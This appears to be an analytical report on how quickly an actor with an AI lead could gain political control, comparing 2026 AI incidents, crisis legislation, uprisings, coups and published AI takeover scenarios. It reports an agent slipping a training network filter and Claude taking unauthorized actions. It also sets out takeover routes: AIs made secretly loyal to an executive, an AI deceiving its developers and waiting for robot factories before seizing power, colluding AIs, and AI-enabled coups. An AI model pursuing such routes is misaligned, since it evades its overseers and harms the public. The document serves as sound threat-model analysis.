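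On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues. The company also cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 after internal tests (AFP, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the internet blocked (dates from Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). Anthropic also paused some of its work after its own incidents, then resumed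 most of it (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

None of these decisions needed an outsider's agreement. They also slowed the companies down. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, although smaller training runs continued during the July pause.

The American government responded within weeks, mostly by asking for cooperation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding weaknesses in software, partly motivated an order President Trump signed on 2 June. A draft existed by 8 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that Trump postponed the signing ceremony in late May because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. He signed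 the order less than two weeks later.

David Sacks, who by then advised Trump from outside the White House, had a large part in the changes to the order. According to a source quoted in Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one, and limited it to the most advanced models. He also got the testing period before release cut to 30 days, from the 90 days in earlier drafts reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump was not keen on the original order either, which made Sacks's task easier. Sacks is still the clearest example here of someone using existing access to rewrite a text in days.

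Ten days after that order, the administration required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to the television station KIRO 7. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, says the government acted on a claim that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. The government used export control law, which is backed by criminal penalties, and it followed no formal process and gave customers no notice. It could act quickly because Congress had granted it this power years before.

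New legislation came much more slowly. In September, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, the administration's framework still had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A Senate bill to make government review of models mandatory was still only a proposal that month (Faegre Drinker (2026)). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said he was acting because Trump was doing nothing, according to AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026). But his order only told state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff rules by 16 November (Mills (2026), *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). A week after that deadline, none of the three proposals for emergency powers or safeguards in California and Congress had been enacted, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

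On 29 September, nine days after that month's incident, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. Kingdon observed that windows for policy change often close because people feel they have dealt with the problem. If the accord has that effect, it will have helped those who wanted no binding rules.

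### Would a crisis come in time?

The three American laws followed three crises in the 26 years from 2001 to 2026, or one every 104 months. If such crises arrive at random at a steady rate of *r* a month, the chance of at least one during a lead of *m* months is

1 − e^(−*rm*).

The table compares this with the AI incidents of 2026. Four of them led a company or the federal government to act within days or weeks, an average of one every three months.

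| AI lead | Crisis on the scale of 2001, 2008 or 2020 | AI incident that prompts a quick decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 63% |
| 6 months | 6% | 86% |
| 12 months | 11% | 98% |

Both columns are rough, since the first rests on three events and the second on one unusually eventful year in which the incidents were probably not independent. Still, an actor can more or less expect an AI incident, but cannot plan on a crisis that makes Congress pass a huge law in weeks. AI incidents have led mainly to pauses, voluntary agreements and restrictions on the leading companies. When a leader's own model causes the alarm, the leader's critics are likely to have the more attractive proposal.

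An unrelated crisis may help a company somewhat, because legislators often attach other provisions to urgent bills. The 2008 US bank rescue included a tax exemption for makers of children's wooden arrows. A company with a friend among the negotiators could get a small favour into such a bill, but a provision giving it control of a public service or an army would attract more notice.

AI would make it easy to keep a draft bill ready for every imaginable emergency. But if ministries and rival lobbyists have similar models, they can also produce a decent bill overnight. Having a draft will then be less of an advantage than it was for the Treasury in 2008, and trust and access will matter more.

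An actor might also try to cause a crisis. Yoon's failure suggests that declaring a crisis nobody else can see is risky. A real disaster would be more convincing, but the actor could not control which proposal politicians took up in response, and they would unite against the actor if they discovered who had caused it.

### Crises that produced no decision

People remember all the fast laws above because they passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting had the country's attention, and polls found overwhelming support for a Senate proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers. Four months after the shooting, the proposal got 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. After another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress passed a gun law in a month. By then 15 Republican senators were willing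 to support a gun law, though the one that passed was much narrower than the 2013 proposal.

A crisis can also fade without a decisive vote. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken the personal data of about 147 million Americans. Congress held hearings and made credit freezes free the following year, but it did not pass a general data protection law in response.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often crises end this way. To get one, researchers would have to list crises as they begin and follow them all, as Baumgartner and colleagues did with lobbying issues. Kingdon's theory is little help for prediction, because favourable politics are easiest to identify after a law has passed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) says the theory explains why agendas look random yet follow patterns, but that one of its weaknesses is explaining the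 long periods when policy hardly changes.

### How long emergency measures last

Emergency powers have tended to last longer than emergency funding. The Reichstag Fire Decree had no expiry date and remained in force until 1945. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but an all-Nazi parliament renewed it twice and Hitler then extended it himself. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible in a text of about 60 words, and presidents were still relying on it twenty years later. In 2006, Congress made 14 of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary sections permanent.

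By contrast, the Treasury's authority to make new commitments under the bank rescue ended after two years, and the extra $600 a week for the unemployed ended after four months. Part of the reason may be that agencies use their powers and ask to keep them, while payments need new money each time.

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, but the ban on live internet access in frontier training stayed in place afterward. The July incident also left OpenAI with monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Such routines can last because staff build them into their work, although a company can drop them as quickly as it adopted them.

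An expiry date is therefore a weak safeguard if the people who gained the power also control its renewal. Hitler kept the powers he gained in the crisis because he was chancellor, whereas an adviser who had drafted the decree would have needed to stay in Hitler's favour to keep any influence.

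## What do uprisings, regime collapses and coups show about speed?

When a government collapses, power can change hands without an election or the consent of those who could normally block the change. Syrian rebels began an offensive in November 2024, and Bashar al-Assad, whose family had ruled the country for more than fifty years, fled eleven days later. If the holder of an AI lead could cause such a collapse, its political lag might shrink to weeks. But it would also have to take power before any rival did.

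### Why governments that look stable fall quickly

People who dislike their government often hide it while the opposition looks weak. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. In his model, people weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of pretending. The people who most dislike the government switch first, and each switch enlarges the opposition, which makes joining it more rewarding for others. In one of Kuran's worked cases, the opposition shrinks to nothing if people expect it to have less than 20 percent support, and grows until everyone supports it in public if they expect it to have more.

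Outsiders see only public behaviour, so they can easily misjudge how close a country is to the tipping point. In September 1977 the CIA considered the Shah of Iran very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. In early 1917 Lenin said that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began within two months. But Kuran chose these revolutions because they surprised people, so they don't show how many stable-looking governments are close to falling.

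Small differences between crowds can also determine how many people join in, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. Suppose ten people have thresholds from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow.

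| Crowd | Thresholds | People who join |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| One person slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| The same, but the last seven people slightly bolder | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 |

In the second crowd, a persuader could make seven people bolder without getting anyone else to join, but lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 would bring in all ten. A small push can therefore have a large effect, but only if it reaches the right person. The average shift in opinion in the persuasion experiments is a poor guide to whether an uprising would start.

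The same sensitivity makes outcomes hard to predict in larger crowds. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people join. If it is just over 12.2, nearly everyone does. Nobody can measure thresholds that precisely, and an AI probably couldn't either, since people often don't know their own.

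Real crowds may be somewhat more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such differences, presumably because someone occasionally joins early and fills a gap. But the popularity of a cause is still a poor guide to whether people will mobilise. They point out that a group that strongly wants to act may do nothing because nobody will go first, while a less eager group with evenly spaced thresholds mobilises completely.

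### Five collapses and who took over

The table measures each collapse from the first protest or attack of the final wave to the leader's departure.

| Country | Start | Leader goes | Time | Who governed first | Who governed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 4 September 1989 | 18 October 1989 | 44 days | Egon Krenz, from the same party | Christian Democrats, after an election in March 1990 |
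| Tunisia | 17 December 2010 | 14 January 2011 | 28 days | the fallen president's prime minister | a coalition led by the Islamist party Ennahda, after an election in October 2011 |
| Bangladesh | 1 July 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 35 days | Muhammad Yunus, an economist | Bangladesh Nationalist Party, after an election in February 2026 |
| Syria | 27 November 2024 | 8 December 2024 | 11 days | the rebels | the rebels' leader, as president |
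| Nepal | 8 September 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 1 day | Sushila Karki, a former chief justice | Balen Shah, after an election in March 2026 |

In January 1989 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, said the Berlin Wall would still stand in a hundred years. Chronik der Mauer's *Chronicle 1989* notes that the state seemed stable to most people then. In Leipzig, 20,000 people demonstrated on 2 October, according to the museum Runde Ecke Leipzig. The reference series Country Studies reports that 70,000 came a week later, when the police did not intervene, and more than 100,000 a week after that. Honecker resigned within two days, and the border opened on 9 November. The growing crowds fit Kuran's account, since each demonstration that ended without shooting made the next one look safer.

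The preparation had taken years. The demonstrations grew out of Monday peace prayers at a Leipzig church, where one activist first heard young people talk freely about politics in 1984, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall*. But the dissidents did not take over the state. In the March 1990 election, an alliance that included New Forum, their best-known group, won 2.9 percent of the vote. The Christian Democrats, who won, had been obedient partners of the communists for decades, and West Germany's chancellor campaigned for them.

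Tunisia's uprising began when Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Trade unionists, some with experience from a 2008 revolt in the country's mining region, helped spread the protests. Ennahda, which won the first free election, had been organising since 1981, mostly underground or in exile. The new democracy lasted about a decade, until President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021. In August 2026 protesters were demanding that he leave and that democracy be restored, according to Reuters' *Tunisia opposition protests against president amid economic discontent* (2026).

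In Bangladesh, a student protest about quotas for government jobs ended Sheikh Hasina's 15-year rule. Students had already fought the same quotas in 2018. *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026) cites an estimate that the state killed 1,400 people before Hasina fled. The day after she left, the student leaders proposed Muhammad Yunus as interim head of government, and he took office two days later. The students had much less influence over what followed. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, founded in 1978, won two-thirds of the seats in the election, while the students' party did badly.

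Syria is the only one of the five where the force that brought down the ruler also took over the state. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the offensive, had its own army and had backed a government in the province of Idlib since 2017. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president seven weeks after Assad fled. The offensive followed 13 years of civil war and came when Russia was busy in Ukraine and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Assad's Lebanese ally. As cities fell, many of Assad's soldiers abandoned their posts, much as Kuran's theory predicts for people who only pretended to be loyal.

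Nepal's government fell fastest. International IDEA's *Nepal* (2025) traces the protests to a ban on 26 social media platforms, although anger about corruption was much older. Security forces killed 19 protesters on 8 September 2025, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day. Protesters then debated who should lead the country on the chat platform Discord and chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, in an online poll. Meanwhile, the army was central to negotiations over a new government, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Inside the five days when Army headquarters became Nepal’s political centre* (2026). The president appointed Karki interim prime minister on 12 September by means outside the constitution, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

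Those four days probably offered an outside persuader its best chance in any of these cases. An AI running thousands of convincing accounts might have swayed the Discord poll, though the president and the army would still have had to accept the result. The leader it backed would have governed for only six months, until the election in March. Shah, who won that election, had been mayor of Kathmandu since 2022. By July the young protesters were back on the streets, this time against him, as Mirza (2026) reports in *Nepal's Renewed Gen-Z Reckoning*.

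Even rulers find it hard to tell what will set off a collapse. *Four factors explain why Gen Z toppled rulers* (Qayyum, 2026) argues that leaders in Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka could have made a small concession but chose to clear the streets. Kuran, by contrast, attributes the French and Iranian revolutions largely to rulers who relaxed their repression. If cracking down and easing repression can both bring down a government, an outsider cannot easily tell which to provoke.

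### More recent cases

In Madagascar, President Andry Rajoelina fled in October 2025 after 18 days of protests over power cuts and water shortages. The military then installed Colonel Michael Randrianirina. allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026) reports that a year later Randrianirina's government had not yet delivered the political renewal it promised. According to Dhar, Randrianirina was arresting the movement's leaders.

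Serbia's protesters won power for themselves, but it took almost two years. They had demanded President Aleksandar Vučić's resignation since the railway station disaster of November 2024. Meduza's *Aleksandar Vučić resigns as Serbia’s president eight months early* (2026) reports that he resigned in September 2026, but only to run for prime minister. Xinhua's *Serbia's Vucic concedes election defeat as student-led movement claims victory* (2026) reports that on 25 October he conceded defeat to a student-backed list, which he expected to win 135 to 140 of the 250 seats. The movement had spent those two years becoming something people could vote for. Even so, Bogdanovic's *After More Than A Decade Of Vucic, What Comes Next For Serbia?* describes it as having no leader and no sharp policy focus.

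Paraguay's president fell much faster. On 3 November 2026 the central bank announced that it had seized Ueno Bank, which claimed more than 60 percent of the country's adults as customers and had links to President Santiago Peña. He resigned two days later, after his own party turned against him. Minutes afterwards the lower house voted 78–0 to impeach him, according to NPR's *Paraguay's president is impeached minutes after resigning following a bank collapse* (2026). Public fury removed the president, but his resignation cleared the way for the vice president to take over, which kept the presidency in the party that had governed Paraguay for most of the past 70 years.

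### How often campaigns and coups succeed

Famous uprisings, like famous lobbying fights, make success look more common than it is. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Fifty-three percent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they reached their goal within a year of their peak. Nonviolent campaigns lasted about three years on average and violent ones about nine.

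Success has since become rarer. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and 8 percent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Governments have learned to outlast protests. Kenya's president, for example, withdrew a finance bill after protesters stormed parliament in June 2024, but stayed in office. Dhar reports that the bill's contents later returned clause by clause in less prominent laws.

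These figures give a rough estimate of what a campaign could achieve within an AI lead. Suppose nonviolent campaigns end at a steady rate, after 36 months on average, and successes take as long as failures. If *s* is the overall success rate, the chance that a campaign succeeds within *m* months of starting is

*s* × (1 − e^(−*m*/36)).

| AI lead | At the 1900–2006 success rate (53%) | At the rate since 2010 (34%) |
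|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4% | 3% |
| 6 months | 8% | 5% |
| 12 months | 15% | 10% |

A skilled actor could improve on these odds by choosing a country that was already close to collapse. But the data include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so the chances are worse for someone who has not yet attracted a crowd. A campaign also counts as a success if it reached its goal, such as the fall of a dictator, whether or not its organisers went on to govern.

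Coups are more likely to succeed and are much quicker. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least a week. Most attempts succeed or fail within a few days, often within hours.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) explains this speed much as Granovetter's model does. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, often by seizing the state broadcaster. A coup thus depends partly on persuasion, but soldiers must have some reason to believe the plotters' claim. Generals succeed more often than junior soldiers because other officers expect people to obey generals. Unless AI systems could do the troops' work, anyone trying to take power by persuasion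 would still need commanders on their side.

A mutiny in Niger in August 2026 failed without the support of the presidential guard. Young soldiers attacked sites around the capital, and some tried to enter the presidential palace. *Niger Junta Regains Control As Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that state television went off the air for just over an hour. The guard drove the attackers back and retook an air base with Russian help. The mutiny lasted about 24 hours, according to *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (ABC News, 2026). The junta's leader, Abdourahamane Tchiani, had commanded the same guard for about twelve years before using it to take power in 2023.

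### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some small groups have taken over large societies in which they previously held no position. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three European conquerors as evidence that a small force with a modest advantage can do this within years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor and took the capital a year later. Afonso de Albuquerque captured several strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

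Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons can explain these conquests. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the conquerors also had more diplomatic and strategic skill, gained from earlier conquests. They knew which local groups would join them and when they could break a promise. He infers that an AI might need only a similar advantage in cunning, and could gain power by advising one human faction against another.

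Several readers objected that disease explained much of Cortés's and Pizarro's success. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca empire before Pizarro reached its emperor. Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Afonso captured ports, so his success does not show that Cortés could have conquered an empire without smallpox.

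The role of allies is harder to interpret. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo sees winning them over as the skill that matters. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall emphasizes the allies' own aims more. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had long been at war with the Aztecs and used the Spanish against them. On this view, Cortés found a society that was already divided, and an equally clever man might soon have died in a united one. Both accounts can be partly right, since the Spanish ended up ruling their allies too.

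Kokotajlo also answers the charge that he picked three lucky cases. He argues that three such conquerors from one small region in one period can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This is a good reply to the charge of luck, but he understates the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who came to arrest Cortés in 1520 and was defeated by him, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Afonso himself failed in 1513 to take Aden, one of the most important ports on his list.

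Even the successful conquests took longer than an AI lead of a few months would last. Pizarro spent eight years on expeditions down the coast, then took another year to get from capturing the Inca emperor to reaching the capital, and Inca resistance continued until 1572. The conquerors could take years because their opponents could not quickly acquire ocean-going ships or herds of horses, whereas a rival AI developer might need only six months to catch up.

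Cortés also tried controlling a ruler, which was the quicker method. He took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in November 1519 and governed through him for about seven months. Then the city rebelled, and the Spanish fled with heavy losses. Moctezuma was still emperor, but his people had stopped obeying him, so controlling him no longer gave Cortés power over them.

### From collapse to control

After most of these collapses, power went to people who already had troops, a party or a respected name. The holder of an AI lead could back a general, an opposition party or a plausible interim leader in advance. But gaining access to them and earning their trust would take time, and in an uprising many others would be competing for their attention.

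Persuasive skill also cannot make a country ready to revolt. Kuran thinks a whole generation of talented revolutionary leaders might achieve nothing if too few people privately want change. An AI company might be better than such leaders at finding a country that is ready, because people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from their government. Kuran argues that a leader needs only to sense that discontent is widespread, and can then encourage others by publicising it. Even the few political conversations people have with chatbots could be a useful sample in a country where nobody answers pollsters honestly. The government could use the same information to find the people with the lowest thresholds for joining a revolt and arrest them first.

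Taking power this way would also leave the new ruler insecure. Kuran notes that revolutionary governments often turn on their supporters, partly because their leaders have just seen how quickly the public can abandon a government. People who joined late to be on the winning side may leave just as readily. An AI leader that gained power through such a movement would have to keep that power after rivals developed equally persuasive models.

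An uprising is more useful to an actor that only wants to block a policy. Nepal's government blocked Facebook, YouTube and other foreign platforms on 4 September 2025 and lifted the ban after the killings on 8 September. The companies got their users back within five days without having to govern Nepal.

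## How fast is political influence gained in AI takeover scenarios?

In the best-known stories of AI takeover, political influence comes within months and mass production of robots comes later. The writers chose this timing, so the stories illustrate what could happen but are not evidence of how quickly it would. They are still useful because they rest on specific assumptions, some of which we can test against history and surveys.

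The table compares three scenarios. One is the ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, April 2025) in which the United States keeps racing China, rather than the scenario's other ending. Another is a variant that Alex Kastner wrote for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In his version, the head of the leading company seizes power. The third is the physicist Max Tegmark's tale of the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, which opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Much of the tale also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*.

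| Stage | *AI 2027*, racing ending | Kastner | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | a company 3 to 9 months ahead of other developers | the same company's chief executive, 3 to 6 months ahead of American rivals | a secret team with no known rival |
| First political access | the company briefs the government in February 2027; officials talk to the AI itself from December | weekly briefings with officials by August 2027 | through the audience of a media company |
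| Trusted adviser | early 2028 | the AI, to an oversight committee, in late 2027; the executive, to a new president, after the 2028 election | the AI advises its own team from the first week |
| Control of policy | mid-2028 | gradually, after the 2028 election | after it has swayed elections |
| Large-scale robot production | a million a month by the end of 2028 | robot factories by late 2028 | the team refuses to build factories that the AI controls |
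| Takeover | mid-2030 | no date; the president becomes a figurehead | a world government run by the company |

### From a committee to a government

In *AI 2027*, a newspaper reveals in October 2027 that researchers at the leading company suspect its AI of working against them. The White House sets up a committee of officials and executives to supervise the company, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. In November, the committee gives a more capable successor more autonomy. By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to the successor directly. It becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials within a few months, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

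The AI controls policy in practice about seven months after November 2027. Thirteen months after that date, it is producing a million robots a month in factories in special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules. It takes over about 31 months after the same date.

The AI therefore gains political influence first, but that does not complete the takeover. In December 2027 it could perhaps stage a coup, but people could still switch it off. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a hostile AI would wait until it had automated enough of the economy to survive without people. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note to *AI 2027* that the AI cares much more about reliability than speed. So it could have acted somewhat sooner, but not before it had factories.

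Several conditions let the AI gain political influence quickly. The company is already trusted, with growing Defense Department contracts from late 2026. Its executives begin taking strategic advice from an earlier model in June 2027, sceptically at first and then more readily as its short-term advice proves right. Officials also fear a rival, because China's best developer is only two months behind when the committee votes. Most of the committee already wants to proceed, so the AI only has to confirm their decision.

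In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, Congress and the courts fail to stop the company because they are too slow, too divided and too poorly informed. This fits veto player theory, which predicts that an actor has the easiest task when it mainly wants the government not to interfere.

*AI 2027* does not rely on superhuman persuasion, and says its plot would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says that persuasion speeds things up because an AI can use it before automating anything, including to win support for automation. But he thinks the scenario would not change much if superhuman persuasion were impossible. *AI 2027* therefore illustrates how fast a company can move when officials already listen to it and want the same things. It provides little evidence about how fast a newcomer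 could gain influence through persuasion.

The lead is also too short to defeat China. The American company is three months ahead in November 2027, but by early 2028 its Chinese rival has a mildly superhuman AI of its own. The two AIs make a deal against the humans, and in 2029 a successor they designed together replaces them. Political influence gives the leading AI control of its own country, but not a decisive strategic advantage over China.

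### Why Kastner dropped the military coup

Kastner's story begins in July 2027, when the chief executive of an AI company starts to fear that the government will push him aside. In August he makes the company's AIs secretly loyal to him. In early 2028 they help persuade the president to use the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to give the company the computing power of rival American projects. Late in 2028 the AIs improve the executive's public image. A politician close to him wins the presidential election that November and appoints him as a special adviser. The executive gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself.

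An earlier draft of Kastner's scenario had a military coup. Kastner replaced it with a political ascent because that would provoke less resistance, not because it would be faster. He reasoned that an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the armed forces could probably manage something less heavy-handed. A note in the AI Futures Project's published version adds that a coup might cause a lot of unnecessary turmoil and pushback, even with a superintelligence behind it. Most real coups succeed or fail within days, whereas the political ascent in the scenario takes about 15 months to reach the election and 17 to reach the inauguration.

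The date of the election also matters. If the executive had gained the same hold over his AIs in December 2028, he would have had to wait almost four years for the next presidential election. Kastner suggests one way around this, modelled on Gerald Ford. The vice president resigns over a scandal, the president nominates the executive as a replacement, and then the president leaves too. Vice President Spiro Agnew resigned in October 1973, both houses of Congress had to confirm Ford as his replacement, and Ford became president in August 1974, ten months after Agnew resigned. That would fit into a twelve-month lead but not a six-month one, and Ford had not planned the scandals that forced out Agnew and President Nixon.

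The scenario requires an ambitious executive and a commanding lead. It also assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check afterwards what those goals are. Kastner admits some tension between these two assumptions. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2 and 20 percent if AI itself does not take over.

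A reader of the scenario doubted that slightly biased social media and a little sabotage of opponents could achieve so much. The reader guessed that such subtle methods would multiply the odds of success by no more than ten:

new odds = 10 × old odds.

An executive who started with a 1 percent chance would reach about 9 percent, and one who started at 10 percent would reach 53 percent. The reader also thought that TikTok could have tilted its feed in a similar way a few years earlier, but could never have put a pro-Chinese candidate in power.

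Kastner replied that the executive starts with power and prestige, and so has better odds than an ordinary person. The reader then accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were wildly superhuman at politics. The two still disagreed about whether a merely excellent political AI would be enough. Another reader saw plenty of research on nudging large groups, but no evidence that an AI could get particular people to do particular things, which the plot requires.

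### Building an audience first

In Tegmark's scenario, the Omega Team explicitly chooses media over manufacturing. After launching an AI called Prometheus on a Friday morning, the team looks for products that are valuable, easy to check for safety and, because manufacturing is slow, purely digital. A week later it opens a website selling animated series that Prometheus made. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months.

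Prometheus turns to elections later, when it already has an audience, so it can reach voters with little delay. Impett's *Prometheus Wired* summarises how it manipulates elections through online media and eventually brings about a world state run by the company. SuperSummary's guide to *Life 3.0* adds that coups remove the dictators who resist.

The Omegas avoid factories partly because they fear that Prometheus would escape if it controlled construction robots. They have human engineers build its inventions instead, including a chain of data centres. A team without that fear might try to build factories and gain political influence at the same time.

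Tegmark's revenue figures are invented, and a large audience does not guarantee votes. Fox News shifted the vote by less than one percentage point in towns where it became available. An AI that produced better programmes for every taste could surely do more, but people who enjoy a cartoon may still ignore its maker's politics. The team in Tegmark's scenario also has no competitor, so it can take as long as it likes to turn viewers into supporters.

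### Two accounts without a timetable

In some accounts, humans lose control without any single seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile AI system. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' work and taxes. As AI takes over more of the work, governments have less reason to listen.

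In this scenario, economic change comes first and causes the political change, the reverse of the order in the other stories. It gives the holder of a six-month lead no faster route to power, since thousands of employers and officials must each adopt AI for their own reasons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is doubtful if people react while they can still vote, as Americans angry about data centres did in the 2026 midterms.

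Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups covers sudden seizures of power but also gives no dates. It describes three dangers: leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, developers could build AI with secret loyalties, and a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. The most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who already hold powerful positions. A president planning a coup, for example, would not need to spend time gaining political access first.

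The final step, a coup, could be quick. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But its report assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and the dangers from AI loyal to the plotters arise only after governments or armies have deployed it. An army that replaces its soldiers with machines must first buy large numbers of them, so this route is also delayed by the time it takes to build them. A plotter who uses AI only for advice, propaganda and legal strategy avoids that delay but still needs human troops.

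### How the timings compare with the record

Real officials have brought AI into government faster than the officials in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the Defense Department starts to expand its AI contracts in late 2026 and struggles with procurement. In reality, more than a million Pentagon staff had used the department's chatbot service by early 2026.

The scenario is less convincing about how quickly officials come to trust the AI. In it, almost every senior official with access talks to the AI for hours a day, and most trust it within months. But in American polls, strong trust in AI hardly grew even as use rose quickly. Officials could still come to trust an AI quickly if it were better than any human adviser, but nobody has yet observed officials trusting an AI that much.

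The political route also appears slower if the contracts are counted as part of it. The trusted-adviser stage takes only a few months when measured from November 2027, but more than a year when measured from the contracts of late 2026, which is longer than the company's lead over its rivals.

Fear of a rival helped to delay President Trump's AI order in May 2026. But real officials have been more willing to act against a leading AI developer than the officials in *AI 2027*, even with China close behind. In the scenario, the White House considers replacing the leading company's chief executive but gives up when employees protest. In 2026, the Trump administration restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's best models and told federal agencies to stop using Claude.

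AI 2027 also never mentions who wins the 2028 presidential election in its racing ending, although the vote falls between the AI gaining control of policy and producing a million robots a month. In July 2027, 60 percent of Americans disapprove of the company that built the AI, and many opposition legislators want above all to stop AI. The scenario has the AI overcome this opposition by managing the economic transition so well that people are happy to lose their jobs to it. Winning over the public this way requires far more skill than a typical lobbyist has, and the AI has to do it within months.

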